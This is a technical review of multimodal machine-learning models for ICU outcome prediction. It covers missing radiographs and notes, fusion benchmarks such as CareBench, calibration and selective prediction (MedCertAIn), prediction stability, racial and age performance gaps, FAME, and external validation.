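Data are missing completely at random if the gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a server fault deletes a day's images. They are missing at random if the gap depends entirely on recorded facts, for example if staff order a radiograph only when the charted oxygen saturation falls below 90%. They are missing not at random if the gap depends on something outside the record, which the model cannot access. For example, a doctor may decide against a radiograph after seeing the patient sitting up and eating breakfast.

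If a server fault deleted some patients' radiographs, patients with and without radiographs are alike, and a model can safely treat both groups the same way. If a doctor saw no need for a radiograph, its absence is weak evidence that the patient is less sick, and an image estimated from sicker patients would probably look too abnormal.

Patients with more kinds of data can have worse or better outcomes than the rest. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, studied 20,000 MIMIC-IV patients at hospital discharge. Among those with structured records, radiographs, radiology reports and a discharge summary, 20.7% returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the others. But in the six-hour data of Ismukhamedova and colleagues, patients with both an ECG and a radiology report died slightly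 less often than average. Doctors' decisions explain only part of such differences, because availability also depends on which patients and years the linked databases cover.

Many experiments ignore these differences and delete data at random. For example, *GLR-MM* (Sharma, Maheshwari and Manali, 2026) tested its method on 9,620 ICU stays after randomly removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the modalities. This imitates data lost to a server fault well, but not data missing because of a doctor's decision.

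### CareBench with most images missing

Fusion has a smaller advantage in CareBench's full cohort, where some patients naturally lack a modality, than in its matched cohort. In the matched cohort, the best fusion model beat the records-only transformer by 0.023 in AUPRC for phenotyping and by 0.030 in AUROC for predicting death. In the full cohort, the leads were 0.009 (0.488 against 0.479) and 0.007 (0.874 against 0.867).

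Much of this decline is dilution, since most patients have no radiograph. If radiographs improved predictions as much as before for the 27% of patients who have them, and not at all for the others, the leads would shrink to roughly 0.006 and 0.008. These figures are rough because AUROC and AUPRC are not averages over patients. But the smaller leads alone don't show that the models handle missing images badly. Separate scores for patients with and without a radiograph would be more informative.

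Yin and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that models need a special design to benefit from incomplete data. The results also don't support their claim that methods built for missing modalities, such as MedFuse, M3Care and HEALNet, beat both the records-only model and the other fusion methods in most cases. The table shows three of the nine measures they report, and the number of the nine on which each model beat the records-only transformer. Models not designed for missing images received zeros in place of the image features.

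| Model | Designed for missing modalities | Phenotyping, AUPRC | Death, AUROC | Length of stay, kappa | Measures better than records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records-only transformer | – | 0.479 | 0.867 | 0.204 | – |
| InfoReg | No | 0.488 | 0.871 | 0.210 | 8 of 9 |
| AUG | No | 0.487 | 0.870 | 0.205 | 6 |
| MedFuse | Yes | 0.469 | 0.874 | 0.213 | 5 |
| ShaSpec | Yes | 0.485 | 0.869 | 0.209 | 5 |
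| Flex-MoE | Yes | 0.484 | 0.868 | 0.206 | 5 |
| UTDE | No | 0.485 | 0.868 | 0.207 | 5 |
| DrFuse | Yes | 0.484 | 0.874 | 0.196 | 4 |
| M3Care | Yes | 0.488 | 0.869 | 0.204 | 4 |
| Simplest fusion model | No | 0.485 | 0.867 | 0.210 | 4 |
| DAFT | No | 0.475 | 0.870 | 0.208 | 3 |
| HEALNet | Yes | 0.475 | 0.873 | 0.200 | 2 |
| SMIL | Yes | 0.447 | 0.860 | 0.192 | 0 |
| UMSE | Yes | 0.455 | 0.842 | 0.179 | 0 |
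| MMTM | No | 0.471 | 0.865 | 0.171 | 0 |

The eight specialised methods beat the records-only model in 25 of 72 comparisons (35%), and the six others did so in 26 of 54 (48%). Three of the nine measures are F1 scores, which are unreliable. Without them, the share is 50% for the specialised methods and 58% for the others, so the specialised methods still have no advantage. MedFuse has the best kappa for length of stay and ties for the best AUROC for death, but it is worse than the records-only model on all three phenotyping measures. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

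InfoReg, the most consistent model, corrects modality imbalance but has no mechanism for missing images. Yin and colleagues argue that missing images worsen the imbalance, because the image encoder is trained on only a quarter of the stays. They tested this by removing up to 80% of the radiographs and plotting the phenotyping AUPRC of the six best methods. AUPRC declined more slowly for InfoReg and AUG than for DrFuse and M3Care, which both have a mechanism for missing images.

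That result supports their explanation, but the experiment could only remove images from patients who had a radiograph, so it can't show how the models perform for patients who never had one.

### Zeros, masks and placeholders

The simplest remedy is to replace the missing image's representation with zeros. Zeros are not neutral, however, as the earlier worked example of gated fusion shows. There the records' representation was (1.0, 0.5), and with a gate of 0, which ignores the image, the predicted risk was 32%. With (0, 0) as the image representation, the calculation becomes:

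*g* = σ(−1.0 + 0.2 + 0 + 0 − 0.5) = σ(−1.3) = 0.21

*h* = 0.79 × (1.0, 0.5) + 0.21 × (0, 0) = (0.79, 0.39)

The log-odds are 0.79 + 0.20 − 2.0 = −1.01, which is a predicted risk of about 27%. The zeros have lowered the predicted risk by five percentage points, even though they contain no evidence about the patient. The network can learn to reduce this error if it is trained on patients without images.

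An availability mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which modalities are present. A patient with structured records and a radiology report, but no radiograph or discharge summary, might have the mask (1, 0, 0, 1). In a gated model, the mask can force the gate to 0 and restore the 32%. In an attention model, it removes the missing item before the softmax. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, masking the third item changes the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

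Liang and colleagues also use the mask as a predictor. A small network converts it into a list of numbers, *z*, which sets a gate for each modality:

gated representation = δ × σ(*Wz* + *b*) × *e*

Here δ is the modality's entry in the mask, *e* is its representation, and *W* and *b* are learned. The model can give a radiology report a different weight when the radiograph is missing. After training, a correction step compares predictions with outcomes for each combination of modalities in the validation data. If patients with one combination had the outcome 3 percentage points more often than predicted, the method can add 3 points to the prediction for similar patients.

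The full method achieved an AUROC of 0.773 for readmission, compared with 0.741 for the best competing model. For death within 90 days of discharge, the gain was smaller, from 0.950 to 0.957. These predictions can use the discharge summary, so the results do not show how well the method would predict outcomes during an ICU stay. Liang and colleagues interpret the correction as the effect of doctors' decisions about tests and care. But it would also reflect any difference in illness that the model had missed, so it may improve predictions without measuring that effect.

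A learned placeholder is a list of numbers, adjusted during training like the model's other weights, that stands in for every missing image. Hayat and colleagues compared learned placeholders with zeros in two simple fusion models and found similar results. This is unsurprising, because every patient without an image gets the same placeholder, which can capture what a missing image means on average but nothing about the individual patient.

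Other methods estimate a separate replacement for each patient. M3Care uses data from similar patients, and GLR-MM combines such data with the patient's own remaining modalities. The replacement can still contain only what the model infers from the available data, so it won't reliably show a pacemaker if nothing else in the record indicates one.

### Training on incomplete patients

A model trained only on complete data can fail badly when an input is missing, because it was never trained to predict from the remaining inputs alone. Hooman and colleagues saw this with text as well as with images. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.76 with records alone but 0.74 with records and text.

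Removing a modality from a trained model can hurt performance more than training with that modality helped. In one study, removing the radiograph lowered a model's F1 score for respiratory failure from 0.63 to 0.51. In CareBench, adding radiographs barely improved predictions of respiratory failure over a model trained on records alone. The two studies use different models and measures, but much of the loss in the first plausibly came from the model's dependence on an input it could have done without.

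MedFuse was more robust because its training included stays without images. For patients with both modalities, its AUROC for death was 0.865 with the radiograph and 0.833 without it. A records-only network scored 0.825 on the same patients, so losing the image cost MedFuse only its advantage. (MedFuse's use of later radiographs probably inflates the 0.865.)

Training on more incomplete data does not always improve a model. MedFuse did better on patients with radiographs when 90% of the training stays without images were left out. The same change raised its AUROC from 0.861 to 0.874 on a test set in which 74% of stays had no radiograph. Hayat and colleagues also tried a simpler system that used MedFuse for patients with a radiograph and a separate records-only network for everyone else. It performed about as well, and they suggest it may be the better choice for phenotyping. This system requires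 two models, but a missing image cannot affect the records-only network.

If all the training patients have complete data, researchers can create gaps through modality dropout, which hides a modality at random during training. If the dropout rate is too low, the model gets little training on incomplete inputs, and if it is too high, the model learns little about how the modalities relate. Dropout can train a model to work without an image, but because the images are hidden at random, the model can't learn from these gaps how patients who needed an image differ from those who did not.

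### Experts and prompts

A mixture of experts contains several small networks (experts) and a router that chooses which of them to use for each patient. MoE-Health trains experts on particular combinations of modalities, such as records with text, and activates the most suitable ones. Flex-MoE also has a bank of learned placeholders for missing modalities. The number of combinations grows quickly, from three with two modalities to 15 with four, and an expert for a rare combination has few patients to learn from. In CareBench, Flex-MoE performed almost the same as the simplest fusion model with zeros in place of missing modalities.

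Prompts are another way to tell a network what is missing. In this setting a prompt is a list of learned numbers, not a written instruction. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring*, use four kinds to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of measurements and notes. For a patient without notes, the model works as follows:

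1. A generative prompt supplies a query for each of the 48 hours. Cross-attention applies these queries to the measurements and produces a substitute for the notes.
2. Missing-signal prompts mark the measurements as observed and the substitute notes as generated, so that the network can trust them differently.
3. The two streams exchange information, and a missing-type prompt adds a code for the overall situation, here "notes missing".
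4. A temporal prompt for that situation decides how much weight each hour gets in the final prediction.

The table compares the method on MIMIC-IV with models that use the same encoders but no prompts.

| Data available in testing | AUROC, prompts | AUROC, no prompts | AUPRC, prompts | AUPRC, no prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.520 | 0.510 |
| Notes only | 0.818 | 0.810 | 0.451 | 0.417 |
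| Both | 0.879 | 0.883 | 0.559 | 0.577 |

Prompts helped most when only notes were available, but that case is less realistic in an ICU, where nearly every patient has measurements. With measurements alone, AUPRC rose by 0.010 and AUROC fell slightly. The AUPRC gain over the strongest competing measurements-only model was 0.005. When notes and measurements were available, the prompts lowered both scores, so a hospital using them would get less accurate predictions for its best-documented patients.

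The results have no confidence intervals, and a difference of 0.005 could easily be due to chance. Yang, Sun and colleagues also chose the best version of the model separately for each missing-data scenario. A hospital would want a single model for all patients, and that model could perform worse.

### Test orders as a sign of clinical judgement

Masks and prompts give a model information about the staff's decisions as well as the data. Doctors often order a lactate test because they suspect a patient is deteriorating. The order enters the record before the result, and a model can learn that patients with such orders are at higher risk, whatever the result.

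This signal can be very strong. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues of about 42.9 million hospitalisations. Models that used only administrative data and care-team activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

Using an order as an input is not leakage if the order exists at prediction time. It can also be sensible, because an order can reflect an experienced doctor's judgement about things that nobody charts, such as a patient's colour or confusion. That judgement is a legitimate input for ranking patients whom staff are already investigating. Relying on orders becomes a problem when a hospital expects the model to warn staff about patients they are not yet worried about, because those patients have no such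 orders.

An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system built into a widely used American record system, had an AUROC of 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. This fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. An updated version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 before the criteria were met, and 0.80 to 0.90 when the test stopped at the first relevant order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Yang, Jiao and colleagues caution that such cut-offs also change the mix of patients and the share with the outcome, so the drop is not an exact measure of how much a model relied on clinicians' decisions.

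A model that relies on whether a test was ordered can also fail when ordering habits change. Suppose doctors in one hospital order radiographs for the 30% of patients who worry them most, and 20% of these patients die, compared with 5% of the others. A model that used only the order would predict a 20% risk of death for anyone with a radiograph. If a second hospital had identical patients but gave everyone a radiograph each morning, the model would predict 20% for all of them, although only 9.5% would die. The same error would appear in the first hospital if it adopted this routine.

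Whether a patient in MIMIC has an available radiograph depends partly on which years and patients the curators included. A model could learn to use this pattern, which would not exist in a working hospital.

Staff may order different tests once they see the model's predictions. A high score may lead a doctor to order a lactate test, and the order itself then raises the score further, even though the patient is no sicker. A doctor reassured by a low score may decide against a test, and its absence then keeps the score low even if the patient is deteriorating.

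Deleting the order columns does not fully hide staff's concern from the model, because worried staff also measure vital signs more often, and the timing of those measurements remains in the data. A better test is to score the model only on predictions made before the first relevant order, then repeat the analysis with other signs of suspicion as the cutoff, such as a note or a request for a specialist. Yang, Jiao and colleagues also recommend running the model in the hospital with its predictions hidden from staff, so that they can't influence orders. This can't show how ordering will change once staff see the predictions, so the hospital has to keep measuring performance after that point.

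## Calibration, uncertainty and errors across patient groups

Changes in how doctors order tests can make a model's predicted risks too high. The risks can also be wrong in the hospital that supplied the training data, even when the model ranks that hospital's patients well by risk. The table shows an illustrative model's predictions for 1,000 stays, 100 of which end in death. To keep the arithmetic simple, every stay in a band has the same predicted risk.

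| Band | Stays | Predicted risk | Deaths | Observed death rate | Predicted risk after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 600 | 1% | 12 | 2% | 2% |
| Second | 250 | 10% | 30 | 12% | 13% |
| Third | 100 | 34% | 33 | 33% | 36% |
| Highest | 50 | 70% | 25 | 50% | 67% |

The model has an AUROC of 0.83, and its average predicted risk of 10% equals the death rate. Its expected calibration error is 0.022, close to the 0.019 that Al Jorf and Shamout measured for MedPatch. But in the band with the highest predicted risk, the predictions are 20 percentage points too high. That band adds just 0.01 to the calibration error because it holds only 5% of the stays.

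The size of an error in the highest band is also hard to measure. With 25 deaths in 50 stays, the 95% interval for the true death rate runs from about 36% to 64%, so we can tell that 70% is too high but can't tell precisely how far off it is.

Some training methods distort the probabilities directly. Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, predict death in a cohort where 10% of patients died, and they give the rarer outcome more weight in training so that the network does not neglect it. If each death counts nine times as much as each survival, a network that fits the weighted data predicts this risk for a patient whose true risk is *p*:

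9*p* / (9*p* + 1 − *p*)

If a model overestimates every patient's odds by a factor of 9, it predicts a risk of 50% when the true risk is 10%, and 86% when the true risk is 40%. The AUROC stays the same. Subtracting the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, from every predicted log-odds would correct the error.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest general correction. It divides the log-odds *z* of a finished model by a single number *T*, the temperature:

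*p* = σ(*z* / *T*)

Researchers choose the *T* that makes the validation patients' recorded outcomes most probable. A *T* above 1 pulls every prediction towards 50%, which helps an overconfident model, and a *T* below 1 pushes predictions towards 0% or 100%.

For the model in the table, the best *T* is about 1.17. It corrects the lowest band almost completely and reduces the expected calibration error from 0.022 to 0.015, but the predicted risk in the highest band falls only from 70% to 67%. No temperature could bring it below 50%, because dividing a positive logit by *T* leaves it positive. For the same reason, temperature scaling cannot undo the effect of class weighting. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant: *p* = σ(*az* + *b*). More flexible methods can correct each band separately, but they need enough patients in the highest band to estimate its death rate.

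Lechuga López and colleagues tried temperature scaling on MedFuse's predictions of in-hospital death. The expected calibration error was 0.032 without it and 0.035 with it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The Brier score stayed at 0.102. The method also made no consistent difference to predictions of death over three months, six months or a year.

The choice of network mattered more. On the same stays, the calibration error was 0.089 for DrFuse and 0.021 for MeTra, a transformer that combines records and radiographs. DrFuse and MedFuse had nearly the same AUROC (0.817 and 0.819), so a hospital comparing them by AUROC alone would not notice that DrFuse's probabilities were far less reliable.

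### Uncertain predictions

In selective prediction, a model withholds its least certain predictions and leaves those patients to a clinician. This requires a measure of uncertainty, and Lechuga López and colleagues use Shannon entropy:

*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

For an outcome with two possibilities, entropy depends only on the predicted risk, *p*. It is highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, so the most uncertain predictions are the ones closest to 50%. Entropy is the same for a patient whose risk the model has reliably estimated at 50% as for one who is given 50% because the model cannot interpret their data.

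*Towards accurate and reliable ICU outcome prediction* (2025) uses belief function theory to combine records and notes. Besides support for death and support for survival, the theory allows a third quantity for support that cannot be assigned to either. Most of the support from an uninformative note can then remain unassigned, so that the note has little influence on the combined prediction.

To calculate selective AUROC, Lechuga López and colleagues rank the test patients by entropy, reject the most uncertain ones and compute the AUROC of those who remain. They repeat this for rejection rates from 0% to 99% and average the results:

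selective AUROC = average of AUROC(*r*) over rejection rates *r* from 0% to 99%

At a rejection rate of 99%, only about 12 of the 1,242 test stays remain. The average across rejection rates gives that result the same weight as the result at 10%, a far more realistic rate for a hospital.

### How MedCertAIn works

MedCertAIn is designed to make a network less confident on unusual or contradictory inputs. It uses a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a range of plausible values, described by a mean and a variance, instead of one fixed value. To make a prediction, it draws several sets of weights and averages the resulting probabilities.

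A Bayesian neural network also needs a prior, which specifies which weights are plausible before the network is fitted to the labels. The usual prior favours small weights and has no connection to medicine. MedCertAIn's prior favours weights that produce predictions near 50% on a chosen set of difficult inputs, called the context set. It is formally a prior over the weights, but in effect it is a prior over the functions that the network computes.

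The context set has 5,347 examples from two sources. The first is a corrupted copy of each of the 4,485 training pairs. The corruptions include deleting the first part of the stay from the records, and cropping, flipping, blurring and inverting the radiographs.

The second source is 862 real training pairs in which the radiograph and the records seem not to match. To find them, the researchers first trained encoders to give the image and the records of one patient similar representations, without using any outcomes. They then measured the similarity of each pair and kept those below this threshold:

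mean similarity − *v* × standard deviation, with *v* between 1 and 2

Training starts from a finished MedFuse network and maximises:

fit to the labels − distance from the usual prior − penalty for confident predictions on the context set

The fusion architecture doesn't change, so researchers could apply the same training to other fusion models.

| Inputs | Context set | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
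| Records | None (ordinary MedFuse training) | 0.670 |
| Records and radiograph | None (ordinary MedFuse training) | 0.659 |
| Records and radiograph | None (Bayesian network, usual prior) | 0.711 |
| Records and radiograph | Mismatched pairs | 0.749 |
| Records | Corrupted copies | 0.807 |
| Records and radiograph | Corrupted copies | 0.841 |
| Records and radiograph | Corrupted copies and mismatched pairs | 0.857 |

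The full multimodal model scored 0.857, compared with 0.807 for the records-only model. Part of this difference comes from the mismatched pairs in the multimodal model's context set, which the records-only model could not have because a mismatch requires two modalities. With only corrupted copies in its context set, the multimodal model scored 0.841, so the radiograph accounts for about 0.034 of the difference and the mismatched pairs for the other 0.016.

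Most of the improvement came from the corruptions. This is a little disappointing for the method, because only a multimodal model can detect uncertainty that comes from disagreement between an image and the records. Lechuga López and colleagues call the gains from using this disagreement modest and suggest that encoders better adapted to clinical data might find more useful mismatches.

### What selective AUROC measures

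With ordinary training, MedFuse has an AUROC of 0.819 on all patients but a selective AUROC of only 0.659, so it does worse on the patients it is surest about. The illustrative model at the start of the section shows how this can happen. Its most uncertain predictions are in the third and highest bands, at 34% and 70%. Rejecting those 150 stays removes 58 of the 100 deaths, and the AUROC falls from 0.83 on all 1,000 stays to 0.72 on the remaining 850. The model gave the remaining deaths a low risk, which makes them the hardest to rank.

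A hospital might still be pleased with this result, because the 15% of patients that clinicians would review include more than half of the deaths. A model can therefore have a low selective AUROC and still be useful for deciding which patients clinicians should review.

The measure can also improve for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Suppose a developer added 2.2 to every log-odds of the illustrative model, the same distortion that class weighting causes. The ranking would not change, but the second band would move from 10% to 50% and become the first to be rejected. This distortion alone would raise the AUROC after rejecting 250 stays from 0.71 to 0.86, even though it made the model's probabilities wrong.

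A shift of this kind could explain part of MedCertAIn's gain, because its expected calibration error was higher than MedFuse's (0.043 against 0.032). The shift cannot be as large as in the example, because MedCertAIn's Brier score was slightly better (0.100 against 0.102). DrFuse shows the same combination more strongly, with the worst calibration of the three ordinary networks and the best selective AUROC (0.785).

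A more direct test would fix the share of patients that clinicians can review, such as 10%, and report how many deaths and errors occur inside and outside that group. Researchers should first recalibrate all the models so that a prediction of 50% means the same for each. Lechuga López and colleagues did not test the method with clinicians, and note that a rejection threshold in practice would depend on the acceptable risk and the staff available for review.

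### Whether a second modality resolves uncertain cases

A hospital could give the model more data on an uncertain case instead of passing the case to a clinician. A 2026 study from the University of Oxford compared early, intermediate and late fusion across combinations of images, tabular data, text and time series for six cardiovascular conditions in intensive care. Multimodal models often outperformed single-modality ones, by up to five percentage points of AUROC. Fusion was especially effective on cases ranked as more uncertain, where it substantially reduced both missed cases and false alarms.

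If this holds up, a hospital could run a records-only model on every patient and use other modalities only for patients near the decision threshold. That would avoid most of the image and text processing, and would also suit the many patients who have no radiograph.

Part of the effect may come from how the cases were selected. The single-modality model makes the most mistakes on patients with predictions near 50%, and a small change in the prediction is enough to move these patients across the threshold. A second, equally good model using the same modality would also correct some of those mistakes if its errors were somewhat different. Comparing fusion with a second single-modality model on the same uncertain cases would show how much the new data contributed.

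Late fusion was the most accurate and robust strategy in the Oxford comparison, possibly for three reasons. It trains a separate model for each modality, which avoids modality imbalance. It combines a few finished predictions rather than hundreds of features, so it needs far fewer parameters, which matters in a cohort of a few thousand stays. The combining step can also correct the probabilities.

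*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) uses this last property. It trains separate models on the first 48 hours of the ICU stay and combines their log-odds with logistic regression:

*p* = σ(*b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂)

This is Platt scaling with two inputs. The regression gives an overconfident model less weight. It has to be fitted on patients who were not used to train the separate models, because a model that overfits its training patients would look more reliable than it is and get too much weight.

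The Oxford result does not contradict CareBench, where several methods beat the model named "late fusion", because that model trains its encoders jointly.

### Stability over time

A bedside model updates its prediction as new data arrive. If its predicted risk of sepsis jumps from 20% to 60% and back within ten minutes, although the patient has not changed, staff will soon stop trusting the model. AUROC does not measure this instability because researchers usually calculate it from separate predictions, not from changes in one patient's predicted risk over time.

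Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, built a benchmark at the University of Pennsylvania to measure it. The benchmark's name, CAREBench, differs from that of Yin and colleagues' CareBench only in its capital letters. For each patient, they recalculate the risk as measurements arrive and compare every pair of times *t* and *t*′ that are at most ten minutes apart:

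instability = average of |risk at *t* − risk at *t*′| / |*t* − *t*′|

One measure averages the absolute change in predicted risk per hour over every pair of predictions. If the risk is 30% at 10:00, 35% at 10:05 and 30% at 10:10, the rate is 0.05 / (1/12) = 0.6 per hour for each five-minute pair and 0 for the ten-minute pair, so the average is 0.4 per hour. A second measure counts how often the risk crosses the alarm threshold.

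The benchmark has six tasks from three databases. Two combine records with electrocardiogram waveforms, one combines records with text, and three use records alone. None uses radiographs. Only the task of predicting death within 12 hours uses ICU stays. The table shows this task alongside the sepsis task, which uses emergency department patients.

| Model | Death: AUROC | Death: instability | Sepsis: AUROC | Sepsis: instability |
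|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.812 | 0.010 | 0.689 | 0.049 |
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.020 | 0.694 | 0.020 |
| Mamba | 0.787 | 0.028 | 0.614 | 0.042 |
| GPT-2 | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.656 | 0.015 |
| GPT-2, forecasting | 0.711 | 0.0001 | 0.658 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.304 | 0.615 | 0.138 |

No model was best on both accuracy and stability across the tasks. Qwen3-32B, a general language model with no training on these tasks, was the best at ranking ICU patients by risk but was nearly ten times as unstable as the next worst model. It generates its risk estimate as text after reasoning through the case, so one new measurement can change both the reasoning and the estimate. It was also the only model to receive the patient's latest radiology report, which may have helped its AUROC. Qwen3-32B is an open model from 2025, and newer ones may be more stable.

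The forecasting version of GPT-2 first predicts the next entries in the record and then calculates the risk from them. Its predictions hardly changed, but it was the least accurate model in the table for ICU patients. A model that always gave every patient a 10% risk would have zero instability, so low instability is useful only if the model is also accurate.

The measure also counts justified changes. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, the predicted risk should jump, but the jump raises the instability score as much as a random one would. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that models tend to score worse on data with more frequent measurements. A fairer measure would compare how much the predicted risk changes in deteriorating patients and in stable ones.

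### Gaps between racial groups

A model can be accurate and stable on average and still fail one group of patients. Yin and colleagues tested for this in phenotyping, using CareBench's matched cohort. They calculated each model's AUPRC, sensitivity, false alarm rate and expected calibration error in every racial group. The gap on each metric is the difference between the best and worst group scores.

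Every multimodal model had a larger AUPRC gap between patient groups than the records-only transformer. DrFuse, ShaSpec, SMIL and InfoReg had larger gaps than the transformer on all four scores. InfoReg was the best fusion model for phenotyping, so choosing by average performance would have led to a model with wider gaps. In nearly all models, including the transformer, the gap in sensitivity was larger than the gap in false alarms. Yin and colleagues conclude that the main problem is missed diagnoses in some groups.

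The AUPRC gaps are hard to interpret because AUPRC depends on how common a condition is. It will be lower in a group where the condition is rarer, even if the model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every group.

Different rates do not explain why the gaps grew when the models received radiographs, since the patients were the same. Part of the reason may be that an improvement adds more to an AUPRC that is already high. This cannot be the whole explanation, because SMIL and UMSE had larger gaps than the transformer despite a lower average AUPRC.

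Error rates are noisier in small patient groups. In the FAME cohort, which comes from the same Boston hospital, 2% of patients were Asian and 3% Hispanic. If CareBench has similar proportions and a fifth of its matched stays are in the test set, about 29 of those stays belong to Asian patients. A condition that affects 15% of them would appear in about four stays, so sensitivity could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The false alarm rate, which depends on the other 25 stays, could change in steps of 4 percentage points. Sensitivity gaps would therefore tend to be larger than false alarm gaps even if the model performed equally well in every group. Reporting the difference between the best and worst groups inflates the gaps further, because it selects the two most extreme results.

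Averaging over 25 conditions reduces the noise, but the same few patients contribute to every condition. The agreement among 14 fusion models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all received the same radiographs and a few unusual images could widen the gap in all of them.

Even a large, real gap in sensitivity does not always mean that the predictions are worse for one group. Suppose every patient has a true risk of either 5% or 40%, a model predicts these risks perfectly, and an alarm sounds above 20%. The two groups differ only in how many patients are at high risk:

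| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 40% risk | 500 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Deaths | 225 | 85 |
| Deaths with an alarm (sensitivity) | 200 (89%) | 40 (47%) |
| Survivors with an alarm (false alarm rate) | 300 of 775 (39%) | 60 of 915 (7%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups but misses more than half of the deaths in group B. A hospital could raise sensitivity in group B by lowering the threshold for that group, but it would then treat patients with the same risk differently depending on their group. When groups differ in their outcome rates, no realistic model can have equal calibration, equal sensitivity and equal false alarm rates, so someone has to decide which matters most for each use. For an alarm that only prompts a nurse to check on a patient, missed cases are probably the more serious problem. If doctors use the probability itself to advise families,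 calibration within each group matters more.

Errors in the labels can also hide a gap between patient groups. The phenotypes come from billing codes, so if doctors diagnose a condition less often in one group, the undiagnosed patients are labelled as not having it. Missing these patients does not worsen any of the model's four scores.

### Differences by age and sex

Lechuga López and colleagues compared MedFuse and MedCertAIn in three age groups and in men and women, but not by race.

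| Group | AUROC, MedFuse | AUROC, MedCertAIn | Selective AUROC, MedFuse | Selective AUROC, MedCertAIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–45 years | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.559 | 0.723 |
| 45–60 years | 0.788 | 0.811 | 0.554 | 0.730 |
| Over 60 years | 0.814 | 0.832 | 0.631 | 0.863 |
| Men | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Women | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.609 | 0.842 |

MedCertAIn improved both measures in every group, but selective AUROC rose more for patients over 60 (by 0.232) than for the youngest patients (by 0.164). The gap between the best and worst age groups therefore grew from 0.077 to 0.140. Men and women had similar results with either model.

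If 200 of the test patients were aged 18 to 45 and 20 of them died, the AUROC in that group would be uncertain by about ±0.12, and the selective AUROC by more. The age differences in ordinary AUROC are far too small to interpret. The AUPRC results are puzzling, because MedFuse scored above its overall value of 0.466 in all three age groups and below it in both sexes. Lechuga López and colleagues say that the consistent improvements do not establish fairness.

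### Training a model to reduce the gaps

FAME tries to reduce differences between groups by changing how much each modality contributes. It uses the first 24 hours of data from 33,721 MIMIC-III patients and combines demographics, structured records and notes. For each group, it compares the error rate *ER* with the overall error rate *OER*:

*D* = (*ER* − *OER*) / max(*OER*, 1 − *OER*)

If the overall error rate is 10%, a group with 14% has a *D* of 0.044 and a group with 9% has −0.011. FAME squares these values so that positive and negative ones do not cancel, adds them, takes the square root and divides by the number of groups. For these two groups, the result is 0.023. FAME calculates this disparity for age, ethnicity and insurance and averages the three.

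FAME adds the disparity to the ordinary training loss as a penalty. It also calculates the disparity separately for each modality and, after each pass through the data, increases the fusion weight of modalities with a lower disparity. In the experiments, the weight on demographics fell steadily. A further step learns a weight for each individual feature.

The table compares FAME with plain averaging of the modalities, FAME without the feature weights, and a model given no demographic data. The gap is an average difference between groups in sensitivity and false alarm rate, in percentage points.

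| Model | Death: AUROC | Death: gap | Ventilation: AUROC | Ventilation: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.93 | 6.9 | 0.83 | 6.9 |
| No demographics | 0.90 | 5.8 | 0.78 | 2.6 |
| FAME without feature weights | 0.92 | 7.0 | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| FAME | 0.94 | 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.6 |

Compared with plain averaging, FAME narrowed the gaps without lowering AUROC. For ventilation, adding the feature weights nearly closed the gap but lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.84. Leaving out demographics gave an AUROC 0.04 lower than FAME's for death and 0.06 lower for ventilation.

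Two problems give strong reason to doubt these results. FAME estimates each modality's disparity with a small, untrained classifier, so the classifier's predictions are close to arbitrary. Its errors are weak evidence of whether notes or laboratory values lead to unfair predictions, and the weights based on those errors may not reflect fairness at all. The ventilation label is also very broad. It includes oxygen therapy and is positive for 90% of patients.

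The most serious problem appears in a third task, predicting a stay of seven days or more, where FAME had an AUROC and an AUPRC of 1.00. Data from the first 24 hours cannot predict this perfectly, so some input probably contained later information. Such leakage can make a model look fair as well as accurate, because a model that makes no errors cannot make more of them in one group than in another. The gap on this task was only 0.06 percentage points. The notes are the most likely source of the leak, since they alone gave an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for the structured records. If the notes did contain later information, the results for death may be affected too.

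Researchers would still need enough patients from each group to test better training methods. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within ±5 percentage points requires about 250 patients with the outcome from each group. If the outcome is death, which occurred in 10% of the FAME cohort, the test set needs roughly 2,500 patients per group. The entire cohort, including the patients used for training, has 2,567 Black, 1,076 Hispanic and 670 Asian patients.

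## Tests in other hospitals and at the bedside

More patients from the same hospital would make such estimates more precise but would not show whether a model works elsewhere. The way researchers choose the test patients determines what a test can show.

In random validation, researchers assign patients to training and testing by chance, so both groups share the same doctors, machines, charting habits and years. In temporal validation, they train on earlier patients and test on later ones, which shows whether the model still works after treatments and diseases have changed. In external validation, they test the model at another institution without changing its weights, its rules for missing values or its alarm threshold. Retraining the same network on the second hospital's data tests the method rather than the original model.

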